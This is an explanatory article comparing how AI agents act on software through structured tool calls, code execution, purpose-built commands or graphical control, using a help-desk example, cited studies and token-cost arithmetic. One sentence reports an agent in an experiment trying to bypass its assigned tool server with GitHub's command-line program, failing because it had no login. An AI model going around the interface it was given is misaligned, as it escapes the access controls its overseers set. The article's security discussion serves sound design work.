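# How AI agents should act on software: structured tool calls, executable code, purpose-built commands or the graphical interface

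## Four ways an agent can act on software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task one action at a time, getting the result of each action before choosing the next. People use agents to fix bugs, fill in forms and clear backlogs in office systems. The model takes in text and images but outputs only text, so another program has to read that text, turn it into an operation on real software and return the result. Engineers call this program the harness. An agent's action space is the set of actions the harness accepts and the form in which the model must write them.

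An agent can act on software in four main ways. It can fill in predefined tool calls, write code for the harness to run, type commands designed for a language model, or use the screen with a mouse and keyboard as a person does. People disagree about which of these an agent should get, and the disagreement is easier to follow after a close look at a single step.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`, the command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model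 returns a final answer. The prompt grows with every pass, and a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), so an interface that returns ten pages where ten lines would do wastes part of that window.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a January 2026 survey of agent designs by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, describes the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At step t the software is in a state Sₜ, such as the full contents of a ticket database. The agent receives only an observation Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ), where Φ turns the state into a screenshot or a piece of text. It combines Oₜ with its memory and feedback on its last action to form an updated memory Mₜ, produces reasoning Zₜ, and draws an action Aₜ from the set 𝒯 of possible actions with probability π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ). The software then moves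 to a new state Sₜ₊₁ and the loop repeats.

Changing the interface changes 𝒯. It usually changes Φ too, because an agent that clicks gets images and an agent that runs scripts gets text. This is one reason clean comparisons between interfaces are rare.

### One step in four forms

The survey's text divides the ways an agent can act into API calls, code as action, agent-computer interfaces and the control of robot bodies. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of operations that a piece of software offers to other programs.) A table adds a fifth category, "computer use", for agents that work through mouse, keyboard and screenshots. Excluding robot control leaves four ways to act on software.

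A hypothetical task shows how the four approaches differ. A company's help-desk system has 40 open tickets that no one has touched for 90 days. An employee asks an agent to close them and message each ticket's owner. The agent first has to find the tickets.

With structured tool calls, the model picks an operation from a list and fills in its arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text format of names and values:

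```json
{ "name": "search_tickets",
  "arguments": { "status": "open", "idle": "90d" } }
```

Someone must first build `search_tickets` and publish its schema, a machine-readable description of its name, arguments and types. The harness passes the call to the server that provides the tool, which runs the operation and returns 40 ticket records as text or JSON. Many developers connect such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering structured tools to agents. Under the July 2026 version of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness gets a list of a server's tools with a `tools/list` request and calls one with `tools/call`. The reply contains the content and an `isError` flag that marks a failed operation. Closing a ticket and messaging an owner would each need a separate tool. Unless the server also has a bulk operation, the job needs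 80 more calls after the search, two for each ticket.

An agent with code actions writes a program, and the harness runs it:

```python
stale = helpdesk.search(status="open", idle="90d")
print(len(stale))
for t in stale[:5]:
    print(t.id, t.owner, t.last_update)
```

A Python interpreter runs this code. If the model writes a shell script instead, a shell (the program that runs typed system commands) runs it. Either one should sit inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts the code can reach. The model gets back whatever the program prints, plus an error message if it crashes. Here it receives a count and five lines, while all 40 records stay in the variable `stale`. Three more lines of Python would close every ticket and message every owner in the same action. CodeAct, the survey's main example of this approach, also uses Python. The convenience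 depends on having a `helpdesk` library to import, or at least an API that the script can call.

The third form looks like an ordinary command-line interface (CLI), in which a user types operations as text. The difference is that a designer has cut both the commands and their output to suit a language model:

```
tickets list --open --idle 90d --limit 10
```

The reply might run to a dozen lines:

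```
40 tickets match. Showing 1-10.
1182  m.ruiz  last update 2026-08-14  VPN drops on office wifi
...
Next ten: tickets list --open --idle 90d --limit 10 --page 2
```

Each purpose-built command runs a small program. The survey calls this an agent-computer interface, or ACI, and gives the coding agent SWE-agent as an example. In coding, typical commands are a viewer that shows only part of a file, such as lines 20 to 65, and an editor that replaces one exact string with another. A raw shell can also do both jobs, but nobody has chosen how much text it returns or what hint follows.

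Under GUI control, where GUI stands for graphical user interface, there is no operation called "search tickets" at all. The agent begins with a screenshot, and its first act on the help desk might be a click on the filter menu:

```json
{ "name": "left_click", "input": { "coordinate": [212, 148] } }
```

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for using its Claude models with a graphical interface, lists 17 operations, including `type`, `scroll` and `zoom`. When the model requests a click, the developer's application performs it on a real or virtual desktop and sends back a short acknowledgement, such as "OK". Only the next screenshot shows the model whether the click opened a menu.

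Some harnesses supply a text accessibility tree alongside pictures or instead of them. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, defines the tree as a structure that the operating system or browser generates for assistive technology. Each node describes one screen element, giving its type (such as button or checkbox), state and position. Shen and colleagues also warn that the tree can be incomplete or missing, depending on the application.

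### Operations, presentation and model

Suppose the agent with the script closes all 40 tickets and the agent with the mouse closes 25. That alone wouldn't show that code is better than clicking, because the gap could have several explanations. The API may let an agent message an owner when the help desk's web page doesn't. Both agents may have been able to do everything, with the script being an easier way to express it. Or the agent with the script may have run on a better model.

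Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, distinguish an agent's tool capability, the information and actions within its reach, from its tool architecture, the way the tools organise and expose them. Their example of a tool that changes both is semantic search over a code repository, which usually brings in a new retrieval method and also lets the model ask in plain English instead of typing search patterns. If the agent then does better, it is unclear which change caused the improvement.

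So their experiment keeps capability roughly constant. Six coding setups repackage what an agent can do in bash, a standard shell. One adds simple commands for searching, viewing and editing. Another replaces the shell with blocks of Python. The plain-English search uses a second copy of the same model to run ordinary bash searches, so it adds no new retrieval method. The researchers inspected 100 of the Python actions by hand and matched 97 to things that the bash-only agents could do or commonly did. They ran every setup with each of three models and compared setups only within a model, which also addresses the third possibility.

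Few comparisons separate the interfaces cleanly. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) forbids its screen agents to run code or shell commands and limits its command-line agents to a supplied set of skills, which are stored procedures or commands that an agent can look up and reuse. These rules are instructions in the agents' prompts, not technical restrictions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 appear on both sides, but GPT-5.5 uses only commands and three other models use only the screen. Comparing the two sides' averages would therefore mix the effect of the interface with the effect of the models.

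A comparison of agents that use the same screen can still vary several things at once. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) gives agents mouse and keyboard control through separate typed functions, a single function with an action field, or Python code. These three versions also differ in how they express coordinates, and only the Python version has loops. The paper therefore warns that comparing them shows the effect of each interface as a whole, not of any single design choice.

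### Mixed cases

Real systems nest these forms. Bolin shows that in Codex the shell is itself a structured tool, with a JSON schema and one required argument, `command`. A shell script therefore reaches the harness as a structured call. It works better to classify agents first by which operations finally reach the software, and then by the form in which the model writes them. Classifying them by the outermost wrapper would put almost every current agent under structured tool calls and make the four categories useless.

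An agent can also control the graphical interface by writing Python. OpenAI's guide to computer use gives the model a function called `exec_py`, which it calls in JSON with a single argument, a string of Python. That code controls the pointer through PyAutoGUI, a library for automating the mouse and keyboard. Shen and colleagues use a similar arrangement on desktops, with a sandbox that accepts PyAutoGUI calls, pauses, simple loops and printing, and refuses the Python modules that would give access to files or the shell. Under those limits, the agent can do only what a person could do with a mouse and keyboard, though it can repeat actions in a loop, so this is GUI control written as code. OpenAI's version could do more because the developer supplies the sandbox. If a script can also call the help desk's API, it is an ordinary code action that can also control the mouse.

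A browser offered as structured tools is the opposite mixture. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a call to `read_page` returns the page's accessibility tree with a tag on every element, such as `ref_4` for a search button. A later click can name the tag instead of a pixel position. `browser_click` in Playwright, a browser automation tool, works the same way. These calls have the same form as `search_tickets`, but they are also GUI control, with a more exact way to specify what to click. The agent is still pressing buttons that the page displays, so if the help desk has no "close all" button, there is no tag to click. Anthropic's toolset also includes an optional function, off by default, that runs JavaScript in the page. A developer who turns it on gives the agent code actions.

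The last case is a command line generated from tool schemas. FastMCP's *Generate CLI* documents a program that connects to an MCP server, reads its schemas and writes a script in which each tool becomes a subcommand with typed flags. The search for old tickets would turn into something like this:

```
python cli.py call-tool search_tickets --status open --idle 90d
```

The same server runs the same operation, so only the presentation has changed. If the harness accepts only these commands, the agent is still making structured tool calls, just in a different syntax. Usually, however, the agent types them into a full shell, where it can also loop over the results, pipe them into other programs and do many other things the server doesn't offer. The term "CLI" doesn't distinguish between these two setups.

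Some systems are hybrids however the four categories are defined. *OS-Wizard* (2026) gives its agent one JSON function with 14 actions for controlling the screen and the task. A developer can also enable an action that sends native commands to a particular application. For an agent like this, it is useful to record which route it took at each step.

### Four dimensions of comparison

Expressiveness covers which operations an agent can reach and how much it can do in one action. A single script, unlike a single click, can process 40 tickets. State is whatever persists between actions, such as a variable in an open Python session or a filter left set on the screen. MCP has no session of its own, so state there may be an identifier that the server issues and the model has to pass back. Failure covers what goes wrong and how much evidence of it the model receives. In *CUA-Master* (2026), which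 uses both shell commands and graphical actions, a command returns its output, error stream and execution status, while a click returns a screenshot. Safety concerns the damage that an interface permits, and checking each action separately is not enough to prevent that damage. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a service can validate every typed call and still permit a series of calls whose combined outcome breaks its rules.

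## The case for structured tool calls

With a structured tool call, the model can only make a request. A separate program checks that the request is valid before carrying it out under its own account, and can keep a record. Most of the argument for this interface depends on this separation between requesting an action and executing it.

### From description to result

Suppose the help-desk agent has found its 40 stale tickets and wants to close number 1182. The company's developers have published this tool:

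```json
{ "name": "close_ticket",
  "description": "Close one ticket. Does not notify its owner.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "ticket_id": { "type": "integer" },
      "reason": { "type": "string",
                  "enum": ["resolved", "duplicate", "inactive"] }
    },
    "required": ["ticket_id", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false } }
```

OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, explains that tool descriptions like this one go into the system message, the standing instructions at the top of the prompt. These descriptions take up context, and developers pay for them as input. The model then writes a call to `close_ticket` with the number 1182 and the reason `inactive`.

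The model might instead write the reason as `old`, which the schema forbids. OpenAI recommends a strict mode that prevents this. Anthropic's API has one too. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the API builds a grammar from the schemas and uses it to constrain the text of each call. In Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, the model likewise determines when to call a function and supplies the parameters.

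The harness may ask the employee to approve the call before forwarding it to the server. The server still has to check the call, even if a grammar guarantees that the ticket number is an integer, because the ticket may not exist or this employee may not be allowed to close it. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate every input, control access and limit the rate of calls. If a check fails, the server returns an explanation marked as an error, such as "ticket 1182 is already closed", and the model can adjust its next call.

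The ticket changes only after that, when the server contacts the help desk using an access token that it holds itself. The token never has to enter the model's context, so the model can't leak it. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, used this arrangement to keep agents on their assigned interface in an experiment on GitHub, a site for hosting code. Their MCP server had a working credential, while the agent's shell pointed to an empty configuration folder. An agent that tried to bypass the server with GitHub's own command-line program failed because it had no login.

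Finally, the server returns the result, and the server or the harness logs it along with the caller, the tool and the arguments. If the developers have also published an output schema, the server must return data that matches it, so another program can use the data without guessing its layout.

Early work on tool use depended more on training. Researchers trained Toolformer (2023) to insert API calls into its own text, and Gorilla (2023) to choose the right API from a large catalogue. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) points out that Gorilla's method requires retraining for each new set of tools. A current model can read the description of a tool it has never seen, so developers can add a tool by supplying a schema, without retraining the model.

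Schema checks remove some mistakes. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that called the wrong tool 23 times per 100 items. Fuller parameter descriptions reduced this only to 22, but strict mode reduced it to zero. Even with strict mode on, the model passed only 61 of 100 items using function calls, compared with 80 using ReAct, a format that alternates written reasoning with actions.

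*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested one locally run model with the same tools under three conditions: free-form documentation, JSON schemas, and schemas plus structured error messages. Schemas reduced misuse of the interface but not semantic misuse, which would include a valid call that closes ticket 1128 instead of 1182. The model completed no tasks in any condition, so this pilot can't show whether better-formed calls lead to more completed tasks.

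### The governance argument

A company with hundreds of employees has other reasons to put a server between its agents and its software. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, by Malik, Talasu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), compares the two approaches on 14 dimensions and rates MCP better on nine, including access control, audit records, compliance and serving many users. It rates the command line better on setup, speed for simple tasks and the model's familiarity with the commands, since models have seen millions of shell examples in training. The two tie on context use and the breadth of available tools.

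Malik and colleagues argue from worked examples rather than an experiment. In the simplest, an agent reads and searches local notes, and they prefer the shell. In the second, an agent queries a production database. With a shell, it logs in as the administrator, so it has access to the credentials and can delete the customer table as well as read it. With MCP, it calls a `query_database` tool, and the server holds the password, permits only reads and can limit which rows each user sees.

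In the third example, 50 developers share a system. Malik and colleagues expect shell access to require a separate container or virtual machine for each developer. A single MCP server can instead recognise each developer through the company's sign-on system, apply that person's permissions and send structured records to the security team. The protocol's July 2026 revision makes such a server easier to run. According to its release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), any copy of a server can now handle any request without shared session storage. Each HTTP request also carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block `delete_ticket` for contractors without parsing the message.

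Logs are easier to audit when each tool call names a specific action. A harness can log shell commands too, and in Codex each one already arrives as a structured call, but an auditor who finds `python cleanup.py` still has to work out what the script did. An entry for `close_ticket` with a ticket number and a user's name is much easier to interpret.

PayPal runs a system of this kind. Saha and colleagues at the company describe a gateway that puts more than 2,000 tools from over 100 internal MCP servers behind one interface. It checks which servers each user may access and keeps structured logs for audits. The gateway shows that central control can work at that scale, though it doesn't show that well-run sandboxes would have done worse.

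The 9–3 score deserves some suspicion. Malik and colleagues assume an unrestricted shell and a properly configured server, which settles several dimensions in advance. An agent using a shell couldn't delete the customer table either if the company gave it a read-only database account. The dimensions also overlap. Five of MCP's nine wins (access control, audit, compliance, potential damage and multi-user support) largely measure how well an organisation can restrict and track its agents. An organisation that needs this might reasonably give it even more weight, while someone tidying files on a laptop might give it none. Malik and colleagues themselves recommend the shell for local development work and MCP for production data, outside services and shared systems.

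The US National Security Agency (NSA) is less confident that MCP provides these protections. Its May guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that authorization is optional, that many implementations omit authentication, and that others keep few or no logs. It concludes that security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". In one of its examples, users gave the GitHub MCP server blanket access, so malicious or compromised tools could read private code repositories and publish the contents in public ones.

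The July revision came after that guidance and tightened parts of the authorization process. It also lets a server list only the tools a caller's permissions allow. But the specification still allows servers without authentication, and the revision deprecates the protocol's own logging feature. MCP gives a company a convenient place to put controls, but the company still has to build them.

### Descriptions that fill the context

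The model's input has to include descriptions of the available tools, and these can use many tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Anthropic estimates that a typical set-up with five servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) uses about 55,000 tokens before the agent does any work. PayPal's catalogue took 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token context window. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) counted about 47,300 tokens for an artificial catalogue of 120 tools.

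The number of tools in a catalogue is not a very good guide to its length in tokens. PayPal's figure works out at no more than about 70 tokens per tool, while Malik and colleagues assume about 700 for each tool on a GitHub server. Because a model retains nothing between requests, the harness must also resend the catalogue with each one. Prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its processing of unchanged text, makes this cheaper, but the catalogue still takes up space in the context, as Saha and colleagues note.

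A long list can also make the model choose the wrong tool. Anthropic reports that Claude chooses less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 tools, and the GitHub server in Alier Forment and colleagues' experiment alone had 44. OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20, though it calls this a soft limit.

Advocates reply that the model doesn't need to see the whole catalogue. On Anthropic's API, a developer can give the model a search tool and mark other tools as deferred, which keeps their descriptions out of the context. If Claude searches for "ticket", the API returns up to five matches by default and loads their full descriptions. The harness still sends every definition to the API, but the model reads only those it finds. Anthropic says this typically cuts the context taken up by tool definitions by over 85%. Its agent-building kit turns the feature on by default for Claude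 4.5 models and later, according to the kit's *Tool search* guide.

OpenAI's *Tool search* describes how GPT-5.4 and later models can load tool definitions when they need them. Developers can group related functions, so that the model at first sees only a line such as "CRM tools for customer lookup and order management". The API adds the definitions the model needs at the end of the context, which leaves the cached text before them intact. The developer's application can also run the search, which is useful when the available tools depend on the customer or project.

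PayPal built search into its gateway, so the search works with models from several providers. The gateway advertises one tool to search and one to execute. The search matches both keywords and meaning, and returns only tools from servers that the user may access. This design cut the tokens used for tools from 140,200 to about 1,300. Malik and colleagues, drawing partly on vendors' blogs, give an even lower starting figure of about 170 tokens for two such tools. That figure excludes the descriptions the agent then loads. With two GitHub tools loaded, their total is 1,570 tokens, still 97% below the original 55,000.

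Tool search can improve accuracy as well as save tokens. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, it raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less, perhaps because it was already better at choosing from a long list of tools. Both models are old as of late 2026, so it is uncertain how much search helps current ones.

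OpenAI notes that tool search adds a step and works only if the model finds the right tool. On Anthropic's API, a search with no matches returns an empty list instead of an error, so an agent that looks for "archive" when the tool is called `close_ticket` could conclude that the operation doesn't exist. For a help desk with five tools, loading them all is simpler, and Anthropic recommends doing so for catalogues of fewer than ten tools.

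### Operations nobody included

Searching for a tool only helps if someone has built it. If the help-desk server only has tools for searching tickets, closing them and sending messages, an agent limited to those tools can't merge two duplicate tickets, even if any employee could do it on the website.

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that call APIs with agents that use the screen. Scheduling a meeting in Google Calendar can take one API call, while a screen agent has to open the calendar, fill in several fields and save the event. Across nine dimensions, the paper rates API agents higher on efficiency, reliability, security and ease of maintenance, and screen agents higher on availability and flexibility, because they can reach whatever the application displays. API agents have particular trouble with mobile apps, whose developers often restrict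 outside access. These are qualitative judgements from 2025, and the low rating for screen agents' reliability may be out of date. Missing operations still limit API agents, because even a better model can't call an endpoint that doesn't exist.

Structured tool calls can handle requests that developers did not anticipate if the tools are broad enough. The MCP specification includes an example called `execute_sql`, which accepts any database query as a string, so one tool can answer many different questions. OpenAI also supports custom tools that take free text instead of JSON, and one of its examples runs arbitrary Python.

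But broad tools lose much of the checking that made structured calls attractive. The schema for `execute_sql` accepts any string, so a query that deletes the whole table passes the same check as one that reads a single row. OpenAI recommends the opposite approach for ordinary functions, using fixed lists of values and careful structure to "make invalid states unrepresentable". With `execute_sql`, the protection has to come from the database account or from a server that inspects the query, as in Malik and colleagues' read-only example.

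Zhang and colleagues describe another way to fill the gap, which is to wrap a series of on-screen steps in a function. If an accounting program needs several dialog boxes to produce a report, a wrapper could offer `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)` instead. The agent gets typed arguments, but redesigning the dialog boxes can still break the tool.

### One call at a time

The protocol adds little delay. Malik and colleagues put it at 50 to 200 milliseconds per call, which matters for reading one file but is small compared with the time a model takes to respond. The larger delay comes from returning to the model after every operation. An agent that makes the help-desk job's 80 calls one at a time waits for 80 model responses.

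Parallel calls remove most of that wait. OpenAI's models can request several functions in one response, so the agent could close all 40 tickets in one batch and send the messages in the next. It would message only the owners whose tickets had closed.

The model still has to write every call. At Malik and colleagues' estimate of 80 to 150 tokens each, the 80 calls take 6,400 to 12,000 tokens of nearly identical text, and the results also take up context. Calls in the same batch also can't use each other's results. If the agent has to look up each owner's manager before sending the message, it needs another round of calls.

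OpenAI advises developers to combine functions that always run in sequence. A `close_and_notify` tool would reduce the 80 calls to 40, or to one if it accepted a list of ticket numbers. In both cases, a developer has to anticipate that employees will need the combination.

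## The case for letting the agent write code

An agent that can write programs doesn't need a developer to build `close_and_notify`. It can write the combination itself when an employee asks for it, run it once and throw it away.

### What a program adds

Suppose the help desk's operations are available as Python functions. The whole job then fits into one action:

```python
stale = helpdesk.search(status="open", idle="90d")
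failed = []
for t in stale:
    result = helpdesk.close(t.id, reason="inactive")
    if result.ok:
        helpdesk.message(t.owner, f"Ticket {t.id} closed: idle 90 days.")
    else:
        failed.append((t.id, result.error))
print(len(stale) - len(failed), "closed. Failed:", failed)
```

Because of the loop, the model writes its instructions once, whether there are 40 tickets or 4,000. The `if` makes the script message an owner only after that owner's ticket has closed, which would take two separate rounds of parallel tool calls. The model reads only the last line, which gives a count and a list of failures. If the employee also wants a chart of stale tickets by department, the script can import an existing plotting library. An agent limited to structured calls would have to wait for someone to publish a chart tool.

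Keeping data out of the model also prevents some mistakes. Anthropic's 2025 post *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into Salesforce, a sales database. With direct calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it out again, which could take another 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting and may introduce errors. A script passes the transcript along as a variable. It can also move customers' phone numbers between two systems without the model seeing them.

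An agent that writes code can still use predefined tools. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script that calls the same tools it could otherwise call one by one. In Anthropic's version, described in its documentation *Programmatic tool calling*, the developer marks a tool such as `close_ticket` as callable from code. Claude writes a Python script, and Anthropic runs it in a sandboxed container. When the script reaches `close_ticket`, it pauses, and the developer's application receives an ordinary request with a tool name and arguments, plus a field identifying the script that made it. The application runs the operation and returns the result to the script, which continues to the next call. When the script finishes, Claude reads only its final output.

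Much of the governance argument for structured calls therefore still applies, because the application can check each request, refuse it or log it under the employee's name. But Anthropic doesn't support strict mode for tools called this way, so a script can pass the invalid reason `old`, and the application or server must catch it.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar system that runs JavaScript. Each program starts in a fresh environment with no network connection and no general file system, and can reach outside systems only through the tools in the request. Programs can't install packages, so the agent can use loops and variables but few existing libraries.

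### CodeAct

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early argument for code in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, calling their approach CodeAct. They argued that models have read far more code than JSON tool calls, that programming languages already have loops and variables, that Python has thousands of packages, and that its error messages help a model correct itself. They compared Python, JSON and a fixed text format on 17 models.

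One experiment used the API-Bank benchmark to test single tool calls. Loops and variables don't help with a single call, so the results mainly reflect how familiar each model was with each format. Code did best for eight of the 17 models, but a preview version of GPT-4 scored 82.7% with JSON and 76.7% with code. Wang and colleagues suspected that companies had trained such models specifically on JSON.

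For harder work they wrote M³ToolEval, a set of 82 tasks in areas such as travel planning and finance, most of which need several calls to several tools. Agents had up to ten turns. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The GPT-4 preview now scored 74.4% with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and code took it about two fewer turns on average. The often-repeated figure of "up to 20%" higher success is this one model's lead, in percentage points. The eight open-source models scored below 16% in every format, too low for the differences between formats to mean much.

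The GPT-4 preview did worse with code than with JSON on single calls, but much better on long tasks. That suggests code's advantage came from loops and variables, since familiarity with Python should have helped on single calls too. But the models tested are long out of date, and the agents using JSON had to take a separate action for every input, whereas current models can make dozens of calls at once.

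### Fourteen newer models

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, repeated the comparison between code and JSON on 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. They used 309 entries from the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. In one condition, the model used its provider's normal tool-calling format. In the other, it received a Python module with one function per tool and wrote a script, which the harness ran. An answer counted as correct only if it made every required call correctly.

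Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code, and GPT-5.6-Terra from 73.5% to 84.1%, while the five Claude models gained between zero and 6.5 points. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 20 and 27 points. Because of these losses, code averaged 77.0% across all 14 models, against 78.6% for JSON. Without those three models, code would average 82.3% and JSON 78.0%.

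All three failed because they wrote the two characters `\n` where a script needed a line break, and Python rejected any script longer than one line. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to model generation. That explanation fits GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5-nano, a smaller model that didn't make this error. The instructions may have contributed by asking for Python inside a quoted shell command. A harness that accepted Python directly, or converted `\n` to line breaks, might have prevented many of these failures.

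Code did worst on requests that needed several independent calls. In two such categories it averaged 71.4%, compared with 85.5% for JSON, and the newline failures explain only part of the gap. Code did better than JSON in a category of real users' queries, averaging 83.0% compared with 73.1%.

Three smaller experiments looked at situations in which code should have an advantage:

- **Long chains.** In 52 tasks, each call depended on the one before, with chains of two to 20 calls. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 80.8% to 96.2% with code. Patel and colleagues put code's lead at 18.8 points for chains of 12 or more, but over the whole set it tied or led for only seven of the 14 models. It was faster for 13 of them, typically taking about half the time, though it used 1.5 times the input tokens.
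- **Many calls at once.** Ten models scored 100% with both formats on tasks needing between seven and 48 independent calls. GPT-5 began to leave out JSON calls above 13, and code raised its score from 71.9% to 96.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 managed up to 70 JSON calls, scored 75% at 72 calls and failed completely at 100, while its scripts made all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 in JSON, so the limit depends on the model.
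- **Irrelevant tools.** Increasing the number of tool descriptions to 128 lowered the average JSON score by 2.3 points and raised the code score by 5.5. Patel and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness. But code had started from a much lower score, and JSON was still ahead with the extra tools, at 81.3% to 78.1%.

Based on these results, Sonnet 5 could close the help desk's 40 tickets in one batch of JSON calls, but it probably couldn't also send all 40 messages in the same batch, which would then contain 80 calls.

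A more basic limit is that the tools in these experiments only returned the arguments they received. One chain asked for the circumference of a circle and then for the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. The model's script called the circumference function, ignored the result and computed 2πr itself. On a real help desk, a script couldn't calculate who owns ticket 1182, so it would have to use the data it got back. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether models write correct arguments. They also warn that the small experiments, with 31 to 52 tasks each, can't establish how well any individual model performs.

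### Tools that return data

In a November experiment, scripts did have to work with returned data. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) used 12 mock MCP servers with 42 tools for jobs such as support, billing and searching logs. Rai fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran three open-weight models on 119 tasks. In the code condition, the agent searched for functions, wrote a script and saw only the script's output. A program checked the final state of the data instead of relying on the agent's account.

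The code condition came in two versions, with and without notes on the format of each tool's results, for instance that a search returns a list of records with certain fields.

| Model | JSON calls | Code with result formats | Code without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

With the notes, code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than JSON calls. It also clearly succeeded more often for Qwen and Nemotron, but Gemma's gain could be due to chance. Without the notes, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with JSON.

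This is probably because the agent has to name the fields in a script before it sees any data. An agent that makes one call at a time can read the first result and see that the field is `owner_id`, not `owner`. MCP servers can publish an output schema with this information, but they don't have to. A company that switches to code without documenting what its tools return could end up with a less reliable agent, particularly if it uses a small model. OpenAI recommends calling a tool directly if the format of its results isn't known in advance.

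Some of Rai's token savings came from searching for tools instead of listing them all. To isolate the effect of code, Rai used a small model to pick a short list of tools, then gave the agent that list either as JSON calls or as code. Code still used 62% to 72% fewer tokens, and all three models completed more tasks with it. But the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and once Rai allowed for that, only Qwen's improvement on a combined measure of success, tokens and time was statistically clear. Rai also wrote the notes on result formats by hand and tuned them on similar tasks, so automatically generated notes may help less.

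*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting app. Using only the apps' own tools, the best model averaged 73.8%, and no model solved 60% or more of the tasks on all three attempts. Code execution improved accuracy, but the share of tasks solved on all three attempts stayed below 70%. The tasks suit code because the model that generated them used code and aimed for problems that require counting, filtering and combining data. Most office work is probably closer to these tasks than to a single function call.

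Coding agents are a different case, because even their ordinary tools read and edit files. According to Patel and colleagues, *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) found that restricting the agent to code changed pass rates by less than three points.

### What the ticket job costs

Providers charge for all the text that the harness resends on each turn. Let P be the number of tokens in the opening prompt, including the tool descriptions. Let g be the number that each turn adds, counting both the model's call and the result, and let T be the number of turns. The model reads P tokens on turn one, P + g on turn two, and P + g(T − 1) on the last. Adding these up gives:

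input tokens = T·P + g·T(T − 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the turns in a long session about quadruples that part of the bill.

Suppose the help-desk agent starts with 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 500. If it makes one call at a time, it needs 82 turns: one for the search, 80 for closing tickets and messaging owners, and one for its report. That comes to 820,000 + 1,660,500 tokens, or about 2.48 million. An agent that writes scripts might take four turns: one to look up the available functions, one to print a few sample tickets, one to run the loop and one to report. Its total is 43,000 tokens, about 1/58 as many.

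But few developers would now make an agent close 40 tickets one at a time. With parallel calls, the agent can also finish in four turns. It searches, closes all 40 tickets in one batch, sends 40 messages in the next and reports. If each call and its result still add 500 tokens, the model reads 10,000, 10,500, 30,500 and 50,500 tokens over the four turns, a total of 101,500. Batching alone removes about 98% of the gap.

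Prompt caching changes the comparison again, because each token is charged at full price only once. The last column below assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that storing them costs nothing extra, though actual prices vary.

| Method | Turns | Input tokens | New tokens | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 82 | 2,480,500 | 50,500 | 293,500 |
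| Parallel calls | 4 | 101,500 | 50,500 | 55,600 |
| Script | 4 | 43,000 | 11,500 | 14,650 |

Caching cuts the script's relative advantage over single calls from 58 times to 20, but raises its advantage over parallel calls from 2.4 times to 3.8. The script and the parallel calls both resend the same 10,000-token prompt, which caching makes cheap. The remaining cost is mostly the 80 calls and their results, which the model still has to read if it makes the calls itself.

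Longer results widen the gap. If the search returned 8,000 tokens of ticket records instead of 500, every later turn would include the extra 7,500 tokens in its input. This would add 607,500 tokens to the one-at-a-time method and 22,500 to the parallel one. The script's total wouldn't change, because the full records stay inside the program.

Code can also shorten the calls themselves. In Patel and colleagues' test with many independent calls, each additional call between 30 and 48 added an average of about 85 tokens in JSON and about nine in code. Below roughly 26 calls, code used more tokens in total because its instructions were longer. The choice hardly affects the bill for a company that closes five tickets a week.

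### The savings in the vendors' posts

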